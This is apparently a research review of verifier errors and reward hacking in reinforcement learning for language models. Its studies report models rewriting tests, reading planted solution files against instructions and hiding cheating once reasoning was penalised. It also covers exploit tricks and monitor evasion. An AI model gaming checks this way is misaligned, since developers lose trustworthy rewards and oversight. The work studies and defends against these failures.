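| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
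| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the format rule mostly delayed learning. The tolerance and "Certainly" caused a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier with the tolerance was accepting nearly every attempt, so its rewards gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. With "python", accuracy collapsed. The policy learned to write Python-style code followed by a made-up "output", since nothing ran the code, rather than simply inserting "python" into a good solution.

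To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if the trigger tends to appear in good attempts. They then trained OLMo on 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of attempts before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
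|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two triggers both appeared mainly in poor attempts, but only the common one harmed the policy, which learned to repeat the prompt, where the phrase appeared, and stopped answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and ordinary learning removed it before the false reward could make it spread. Rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage did spread, because training reinforced them along with the good attempts in which they appeared.

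A trigger does no harm if the policy never produces it. When Egashira and colleagues started from a small Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python", so training with the faulty verifier worked as well as training with a perfect one. The policy also no longer favored the trigger when it worked only half the time, because it then earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1.

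The verifier's initial error rate can be misleading. In one comparison, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse than when it accepted them on both sides, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

A verifier's error rates also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. They also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy measured before training only roughly predicts whether the policy will improve, and it can fail to reflect loopholes the policy hasn't found yet.

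False negatives were less dangerous, even when they were extreme. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at the start included nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating odd strings of English words. Both models then learned the arithmetic. However, if the verifier had rejected every answer to a whole class of problems, the policy would have learned nothing about that class.

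Some systematic false positives are not exploitable in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies faults that were already present in a real set of programming tests, rather than planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests. The policy did not produce more false positives over 800 steps. A wrong program may have needed a different mistake to pass each task's tests, so training would have had no single habit to reinforce.

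### Wrong answer keys

When the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier always rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. J for that question is therefore zero or negative, even if the average J over the whole dataset is well above zero.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only the model's own wrong answers as the answer key, and reported a MATH-500 score within 5% of the score from training on correct labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of those "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the matcher failed to recognise an equivalent form. After checking the full dataset, they removed 16.4% of it.

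A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. When the answer key consisted of random whole numbers, the model fell below its untrained level.

An answer key made from the model's own mistakes is harmful because the model can easily repeat them. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong key than from the correct one. Its outputs also became less varied, and when given several tries at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

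Zhu and Kang found similar losses from human errors. In BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, they checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals. A method designed to correct for noisy rewards didn't reliably help, and on the mathematics problems it failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true share of wrong labels. The method assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but each question's answer key is either right or wrong.

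One paper finds that noise is nearly harmless and another that it is destructive, but part of the disagreement is in the wording. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% wrong labels, the improved training methods that Zhu and Kang tested ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data, depending on the benchmark. The losses are fairly close, though the models and tests differ.

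The rest of the disagreement is about which mistakes earn reward. Flipping the reward for a question rewards every wrong answer, and these mistakes have little in common. A wrong answer key rewards the same single wrong answer each time the question comes up. If the model already tends to give that answer, training reinforces the flawed reasoning behind it. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in much the same way.

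Faults in real training tasks are usually closer to Zhu and Kang's case, because most verifiers give the same verdict every time for the same answer. In the SWE-Gym experiment described earlier, replacing faulty tasks improved the trained model, which is consistent with this. Lv and colleagues' result is therefore not a good reason to skip checking the answer key.

### Hacks learned from examples

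Whether a policy finds a loophole also depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model gets some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. One file contains the problem and a blank for the expression, and a second contains the test. The model can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate program, not used in training, checks the expression against the original problem.

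Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. All eight could have exploited the loophole, but only two, both from the Qwen family, learned to do so. The other six improved at the actual task.

They then gave those six models worked examples before reinforcement learning, which is common practice. OpenAI's o4-mini had produced 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. After seeing the examples, the models still almost never cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the cheating began to spread. In two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts, and their ability to solve the real problems declined. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at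 all.

The examples also determined how the models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had seen the examples, nearly always rewrote the test so that it passed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target to a number it could reach.

In a follow-up with small models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Cheating emerged in most of the models even when only 5% of the examples (100) cheated, and it started sooner at 10% or 20%. The filter had kept the cheating examples because it used the same faulty test as the reward. Filtering with the true check instead would have removed them.

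EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that models can be slow to exploit verifier errors, even when researchers try to make them cheat. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and hinted at the loophole in each problem's description. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, under many variations of reinforcement learning. In the example run they show, the measure of hacking rose five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests missed. Hacking increased readily only when the prompt told the models to look for loopholes.

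The team then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Models that find exploits equally well can therefore differ in how often they use them without being told to look. If a model rarely attempts an exploit, reinforcement learning has few successful hacks to amplify, but the same loophole can become dangerous when the developer changes the base model or adds worked examples.

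### When hacked attempts take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for this amplification. They sort attempts into correct (C), hacked (H) and rejected (N), where a hacked attempt is any false positive. The verifier's verdicts stay fixed throughout training, and it accepts every correct attempt. Let q be the hacked share, the proportion of accepted attempts that are wrong. For each group, let s be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would most increase the logarithm of that group's probability. The hacked share then grows exactly when

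(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_C‖² > 0

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct attempts over rejected ones also makes the model prefer hacks over correct attempts. It can be positive or negative. For example, a program that hard-codes the test cases has much in common with one that handles every case, so learning to write code could favour either.

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q. Hacks receive the same reward as correct attempts, so the more common they are, the more they affect the next update. Their share can therefore grow faster as it gets larger.

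In the simplest model, the policy chooses among one correct, one hacked and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. The first term is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0. The hacked share therefore grows if hacks make up more than half of the accepted attempts, and shrinks otherwise.

The verifier in the first example had a hacked share of 32% at a 20% success rate and 85% at a 2% success rate. If its false positives all came from one repeatable trick rather than chance, training in this simple model would eliminate the trick at the 20% success rate but let it take over at the 2% rate. Exploitable errors are therefore most dangerous on hard tasks, where honest success is too rare to compete with the trick.

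The threshold of one half doesn't apply to real networks, in which one change to the parameters affects many responses at once. In a simulation where responses shared features, the share of hacks grew even when it started at 30%. Correctness rose at first, because the verifier was accepting more correct attempts as well as more hacks, and then fell. Correctness improved throughout the recorded period when the share of hacks started at 10%, and declined throughout when it started at 50%.

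Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those digits and wrong in the others. The model first trained on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40% were wrong and rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

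### Why the training record can't reveal the hacks

A developer watching that run would have seen the reward climb to nearly 100%, just as it would in a successful run. Moya and colleagues prove that examining the same data more closely would not have shown whether the accepted attempts were correct. Their argument compares two worlds with the same verifier, starting model and random choices during training. Every accepted attempt is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. The first prompt and first attempt are the same in both, so the verifier gives the same reward and the optimiser makes the same update. The second attempt is then also the same, and this continues until the end of training, so both runs produce the same data.

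The two worlds produce identical training records, including every reward, probability and gradient, so a monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both or in neither. Even a developer who knows that some accepted attempts are hacks can't tell from the record which ones they are, because the same record could come from a world where the hacks and the correct attempts are swapped. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce hacks rather than correct attempts.

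The acceptance rate alone doesn't determine how many tasks the policy solves. A rate of 25% fits the first example, in which the policy solves 20% of the tasks and the verifier makes both kinds of error, but it also fits a perfect verifier and a policy that solves 25%. Scoring more attempts with the same verifier would estimate the acceptance rate more precisely, but it wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

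The proof rules out monitoring that relies only on the reward and statistics derived from it, such as a sudden jump in the training curve. A person who reads the attempts and knows that all the digits matter can still see that an answer is wrong, because they have knowledge of the task that isn't built into the verifier. A language model reading the attempts may be able to do the same. To learn how many accepted attempts are wrong, the developer needs an independent source of correct labels, such as an audit of a sample.

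### Gains from random rewards

According to Rad and colleagues' theory, a model should learn nothing from a verifier whose verdicts don't depend on the attempt, because J is zero. In their experiment, training with such a verifier added only 0.6 points. But Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the dispute that followed. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME.

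Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits the size of each update. The effects of clipping don't cancel out exactly, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in code, and if it is right more often when it does, accuracy rises even though the rewards contain no information about correctness.

Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might therefore only help it recall memorized answers. On a benchmark that couldn't have been in its training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

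Chen and colleagues object that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the result. They also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and they think the strength of the starting model matters more.

The evidence of memorisation is strong enough that the 21.4-point gain shouldn't be treated as a measure of better reasoning, but memorisation doesn't explain the gains in other model families. The three groups used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so the cause is still unclear. All their results suggest that a model's existing behaviour can matter more than the reward. A developer who wants to show that a reward works should therefore train a second copy of the model on random rewards and compare the two on problems published after the model's training data cutoff.

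### How far the evidence reaches

This dispute matters for the rest of the literature because any result that relies on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500 may partly reflect memorised problems. Gupta and Joshi found 46 studies that trained a policy with an imperfect verifier, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors for agents that use tools over many steps. The SWE-Gym experiment is an exception, but its model had only 9 billion parameters.

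Findings on how readily models cheat differ even within the Qwen family. Khalifa and colleagues found Qwen models more prone to cheating than a Llama model of similar size, while EleutherAI found them more resistant than GPT-OSS. The two studies used different tasks, loopholes and versions of Qwen. A developer can't assume from either result that a new model won't exploit a known loophole.

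## Finding and closing loopholes before and during training

A developer who can't predict whether a new model will exploit a loophole can still search for loopholes first. Before training, the developer confirms that each task is solvable and moves tests and answers out of the agent's reach. Another agent then searches for wrong solutions that pass, and the developer fixes the checks and repeats the search. During training, people read samples of accepted attempts and track a second measure that isn't used in the reward. If the reward and the second measure diverge, they stop the run or roll it back.

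### Confirm that the task is solvable

The easiest check is to run the reference solution and confirm that it passes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) dropped one of 50 coding tasks after this check because the developers' own fix failed in the audit's set-up. The run should use the agent's sandbox and permissions, since a solution that needs a website the sandbox blocks may work only on its author's machine.

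Unsolvable tasks waste computing time and can also lead agents to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that when a target is offline or a task can't be completed, agents often look for a workaround and may go outside the permitted scope. The exception is a task that a designer makes impossible on purpose, rewarding the agent for reporting the obstacle.

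### Put tests and answers out of reach

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on technical work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. In the baseline environment, as in many public benchmarks, grading scripts and some of the grader's data sat in folders that the agent could read. Thaman sorted the exploits into six kinds, and each has a fairly direct defence:

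| Kind | What the agent does | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from files near the task | Remove those files from the sandbox |
| Tampering | Changes the code or settings that measure its work | Grade outside the sandbox, with a clean copy |
| Skipped steps | Fabricates an intermediate result | Recompute each intermediate result |
| Parser exploits | Submits output that satisfies only a shallow format check | Check the content and reject malformed output |
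| Special-casing | Handles only the cases it expects the tests to cover | Test on hidden cases |
| Disruption | Crashes or stalls the grader | Give no reward when grading fails |

Skipped steps made up 31% of the exploits and leakage 24%. Thaman then hardened the environment by randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, enforcing strict output formats, protecting the files that affect grading and restricting what the agent could read. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the changes didn't make the tasks noticeably harder to solve honestly. The best single measure, stricter boundaries around the evaluation, cut exploits by 41.5%, less than the combination did.

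Thaman tested 13 finished models, and all of them cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, which had the same loopholes but needed about twice as many tool calls to solve honestly. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer should therefore test for loopholes on the hardest tasks in the training set. Thaman did not train models on the hardened tasks, so the experiment can't show how much hardening changes what a policy learns.

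Telling the agent not to look is a poor substitute for removing the files. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put a folder with the reference solution and the tests into the sandbox of 89 command-line tasks. File watchers recorded every access to them, so nobody had to judge whether a hack had occurred. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent opened or changed the planted files:

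| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Avoid any information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Don't open solution or test files | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Don't read this folder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

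The first row probably mixes cheating with ordinary exploration, because nothing in the task prompt forbade opening the folder. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it. The second row is closer to the situation of a developer, who can't name a loophole they haven't found. Four of the five agents still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs, and Gemini did so in 60%. Even a precise ban left gaps. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder, but it ran the scripts in it and reasoned that running them might be allowed.

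Roth and colleagues point out that these rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, because the watchers miss any exploit that doesn't touch the planted files. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so developers can learn a good deal from short trials about whether agents look for answers.

### Have another agent attack the checks

Once the obvious leaks are closed, the developer gives an agent the task and asks it to pass without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a test of this kind on 1,860 command-line tasks. Three leading models attacked each task without seeing the verifier's code, and a judge discarded passing attempts that solved the task honestly. The models found hacks in 409 tasks, or 22%. People checked the first 49 and found no mistakes.

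One attack per task is not enough to find loopholes reliably. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, a single try will miss the loophole 90% of the time, but 20 tries will all miss it only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Building *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of exploits, took more than 40,000 trials, or over 21 per task. These identified 395 candidates, of which 331 were kept after a more demanding round of attacks.

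The attacker's skill matters as well. Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and called a task hackable if it accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. To test for differences, a model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the script ran on both versions. These are the percentages of hackable tasks, averaged over three runs for Claude Sonnet 5.5:

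| Attacker | Differs on any input | Differs on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without an excerpt of the reference | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The last column is the safer estimate, because a patch can differ from the reference on some unmentioned input and still be a valid fix. The last row most closely matches training, where the policy doesn't see the reference. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, so none of these figures is a general rate for coding tasks.

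Comparing patches with the reference also removes false alarms. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct fix. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 as 28.6%, but three of the 14 tasks it counted as "hackable" turned out to pass only with the correct fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked without the excerpt, 31% of the patches it offered as passing exploits were the reference fix.

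Attacks still succeed on carefully repaired tasks. After the 404-hour repair of SWE-Bench Pro V2 described earlier, Rajan found hacks in 23 of 100 sampled tasks, mostly because the tests still covered too little. The rates were lower on DeepSWE (9 of 112) and Terminal-Bench 4.1 (2 of 62). These figures measure how many tasks can be hacked, which is more than agents hack unprompted. Of 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to DeepSWE's leaderboard, model reviewers confirmed 12 as wrong. Training can narrow this gap by making agents hack more, since it reinforces any exploit the policy happens to find.

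A second way to find loopholes is to corrupt a correct answer and test whether the verifier still accepts it. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan scaled, shuffled or blanked parts of the reference output. Five verifiers accepted output that was clearly wrong, including one that checked little beyond the size of a table. An agent told to attack the same benchmark had failed on all 61 tasks it finished. It makes sense to use both methods, because attackers look for shortcuts, while corrupted answers expose loose tolerances and fields that the verifier doesn't check.

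### Repair, then attack again

Repairing a loophole usually means adding a test, and that test can be wrong too. As mentioned earlier, Rajan's audit found that 61.9% of the new tests written by a language model rejected even the reference patch. Asking a model to judge whether a repair worked was no better. In the 61 cases that could be checked by running the tests, the judge wrongly credited 30 tests with blocking an exploit. It reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

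A repair therefore counts only if the new test, when actually run, passes on the reference and fails on the exploit. Running the test on several other correct programs, as recommended earlier, guards against a test that fits only the reference. Under this rule, later versions of the audit produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set. No test met both conditions for the other 34, so those loopholes stayed open.

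Those wrong fixes came from SWE-smith's collection of agent attempts, which had all passed their tests and had already been used as worked examples to train a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. In one sample of 873 attempts, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case the issue described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. The main weakness of this result is that no person labelled the cases. But it shows why developers should audit worked examples as well as training tasks, since a few cheating examples were enough to seed cheating in the Countdown-Code experiments.

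After each repair, the attacker tries again, because closing one loophole can leave a neighbouring one open. Rajan cites a loop of attack and repair that cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi screened the environments for its MiMo models in similar rounds before training. It kept auditing attempts afterwards, since an improving policy can find shortcuts that the attackers missed.

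### Read samples of accepted attempts

Because the training record can't reveal which accepted attempts are wrong, someone has to read some of them. Suppose that 1% of accepted attempts are hacks. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

By the same calculation, if a sample of 300 attempts contains no hacks, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million attempts, a 1% rate would still mean 26,500 rewarded hacks if the verifier accepted half of the attempts.

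The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every hack. A reader who catches only half of them needs about 600 attempts for the same confidence. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, but hacks tend to cluster in a few faulty environments. If one environment in 100 is hacked on every attempt, 300 attempts from 300 different environments will include a hack with 95% probability, while 300 attempts from ten environments will include one with about 10% probability (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Reading one attempt from each of many environments is therefore better than reading many attempts from a few. Where the reward is graded, the reader should also read the highest-scoring attempts, since a successful hack is likely to be among them. These should be counted separately from the random sample.

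A long agent attempt can take an hour to read, so a program or model usually screens the attempts first. People then need to check some of those it didn't flag. Thaman read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. A sample of 50 is small enough that up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits.

### Follow a second measure and keep the checkpoints

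Reading finds only hacks that a reader can recognise, but a second measure of performance can reveal that something is wrong before anyone knows what it is. This could be hidden tests written by other people for a coding agent, or experts' marks on a fixed set of questions for written reports. The measure must not be part of the reward, and it should fail in different ways from the verifier, because scores on held-out tasks graded by the same faulty tests would rise along with the reward.

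The developer should decide in advance how large a gap will stop the run, because scores vary by chance. With 300 test tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.9 points. A fall of less than about 8 points between two checkpoints could therefore be noise. Using the same tasks each time narrows that margin.

If the reward keeps rising while the trusted measure falls, the developer stops the run and reads the attempts with the highest reward. Fixing the environment doesn't remove a habit the policy has already learned, so it is more reliable to close the loophole and resume from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared. This is possible only if the developer has saved checkpoints often enough.

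### Anthropic's rollback and freeze in 2026

Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards only late in training, and began building tools to monitor training for undesirable behavior. By 2026, an automated system reviewed every environment before and during a training run.

In February, Anthropic staff saw signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, after learning to do so in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The verifier evidently scored caveats as honesty, whether or not they were useful. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

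The rollback dealt with one run, but the larger problem was that by spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge every flag, and staff could not fix hacks and misconfigurations as fast as they appeared. Staff also discovered that errors in the training software had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and set a common specification that rewards and environments must now meet. The teams that owned the environments used the pause to test and repair them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Each one had to be fixed and recertified before it could return to training.

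Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many times this happened, but says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The mistake is easy to make when most environments are sound. If 10% of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest, a third of its 135 flags are false, and a reviewer who keeps seeing false alarms will start to expect them. Following Rajan's approach, a reviewer could dismiss a flag only after running the suspected hack and seeing it fail.

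Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse behaviour, and that the flaws it missed contributed to incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Neither claim can be tested directly, since nobody trained the same model without the clean-up. A separate experiment with deliberately flawed environments, described in the next section, offers some support.

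### How penalties can teach concealment

When a monitor catches a hack during training, the obvious response is to remove the reward. In *MiMo-V2.6*, a grading agent sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the advantages are computed. The paper reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training, which could mean that the policy stopped hacking or that the grader no longer recognised its hacks.

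The risk comes from how GRPO compares attempts. Suppose all eight attempts in a group cheat and pass, seven in a way the monitor detects and one in a way it misses. Without a penalty, all eight rewards are equal, so GRPO reinforces none of the attempts. If the penalty cuts the rewards of the seven detected hacks to zero, the undetected one gets an advantage of +2.65. Putting the monitor into the reward makes it part of the verifier, so the hacks it misses become false positives that the model can learn to exploit.

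In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Countdown-Code environment. Their monitor caught every attempt that replaced the test with one that always passes, and nothing else. When they penalised the attempts it caught, the model stopped replacing the test and learned instead to delete the rule that each number may appear only once, which it did in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen a hack rate of zero. The size of the penalty made little difference. In six smaller environments, discarding the flagged attempts instead of penalising them also left high rates of undetected hacking.

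Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning is riskier still, because the model can continue the behaviour without writing about it. Ward and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), in which a model penalised for reasoning that revealed cheating learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Anthropic says it tries not to train on written reasoning for the same reason, although some of its runs did so by accident.

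This kind of penalty also removes useful evidence. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often describing them as a sensible way to save time. Those justifications help people find the loophole, but only while the model has no incentive to leave them out.

The safest response to a detected hack is to repair the environment so that the hack no longer earns reward. Repairs take time, and some loopholes have no known fix. A developer who penalises hacks in the meantime should keep at least one other monitor, or a human reader, whose judgments don't affect the reward. Anthropic took a related precaution in the summer of 2026, when it modified a classifier that monitors training sandboxes for escapes so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

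### Correcting training with audits

Two recent methods try to use information about hacks without simply rewarding their absence. Moya and colleagues start from audits, which reveal whether particular accepted attempts are correct. Let g be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters most increases the verifier's acceptance rate, and h the direction that most increases the probability of the audited hacks. Their method changes the parameters along

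g − λPh

where λ sets the strength of the correction and P removes the part of h that points along g.

The projection P stops the correction from slowing the growth in acceptance. Without it, pushing against hacks could also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters affect both. Every accepted attempt is either correct or a hack, so if the correction lowers the probability of hacks by two percentage points and leaves the total probability of acceptance unchanged, the probability of correct attempts must rise by two points.

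In the digit-replacement task described earlier, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of answers correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it covered a random quarter of them.

The guarantee assumes accurate audits and a verifier that never rejects correct work. It also holds exactly only for infinitely small steps along exact gradients. The number of audits needed is a bigger obstacle. If half of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had been accepted, auditing a quarter of those would have required more than 660,000 audits. Auditing a smaller share makes the correction noisy because each audited hack must be given more weight, a hundredfold at an audit rate of 1%. A program that could audit so many attempts accurately would be good enough to serve as the reward.

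### Confining hacks to parameters that can be removed

GRAFT, the method that Ward and colleagues propose, needs only a monitor that recognises some of the hacks. It adds two small sets of new parameters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard:

1. Both sets are active while the model attempts the task, and the reward stays as it is, hacks included.
2. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the set to be discarded, at double strength.
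3. All other attempts update both sets.
4. In parallel, the set to be kept trains by itself in a separate environment, ideally one without loopholes.
5. After training, the developer deletes the set to be discarded.

Since a flag doesn't lower the reward, the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor. In the Countdown-Code experiment, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When both sets learned from every attempt, deleting one still left hacks in about 22% of attempts, so most of the benefit came from routing the updates.

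It is less clear why hacks the monitor can't detect also disappear, since they still update the parameters that are kept. In this experiment, the easy, detectable hack already earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the policy to find others. That can't explain all the results, because in some of the smaller environments the model used undetectable hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the deleted parameters absorb a general tendency to hack, but they call their evidence for this weak.

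They also applied the idea to imitation training, with a 32-billion-parameter model and attempts from *Terminal Wrench*. Half of the attempts were hacks, and GRAFT received labels for only a fifth of the hacks. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT-trained model did so on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most of the methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had one training run.

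GRAFT can fail if the full model comes to hack on every attempt, because no honest successes are then left to learn from. It can also fail if skills needed for the task end up in the parameters that the developer deletes. In several tests, a plain penalty led to better task performance. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, single-turn tasks, and simple monitors chosen because penalties were known to backfire with them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the limits on model size and monitors in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. GRAFT also lets the model keep hacking until training ends, so when the model is an agent with tools, the sandbox has to contain everything it tries during training.

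## What flawed rewards teach beyond the training task

Rewards on a coding task adjust the same parameters the model later uses to answer customers or review other people's code. A model that earned reward by cheating could therefore behave worse on work unrelated to its training tasks. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, cheating spread to similar tasks, but the results conflict on whether it also leads to deception, sabotage and other serious misbehaviour.

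### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The best-known evidence that flawed rewards can affect behavior beyond the training task comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) first made sure that a pretrained model knew three ways to cheat on programming tasks. It could end the program early with the exit code that signals success, return an object that counts as equal to anything so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds, or patch the testing software to report every test as passed. In the main version of the experiment, the model learned about these tricks from synthetic documents during further pretraining. In another version, the prompt described them.

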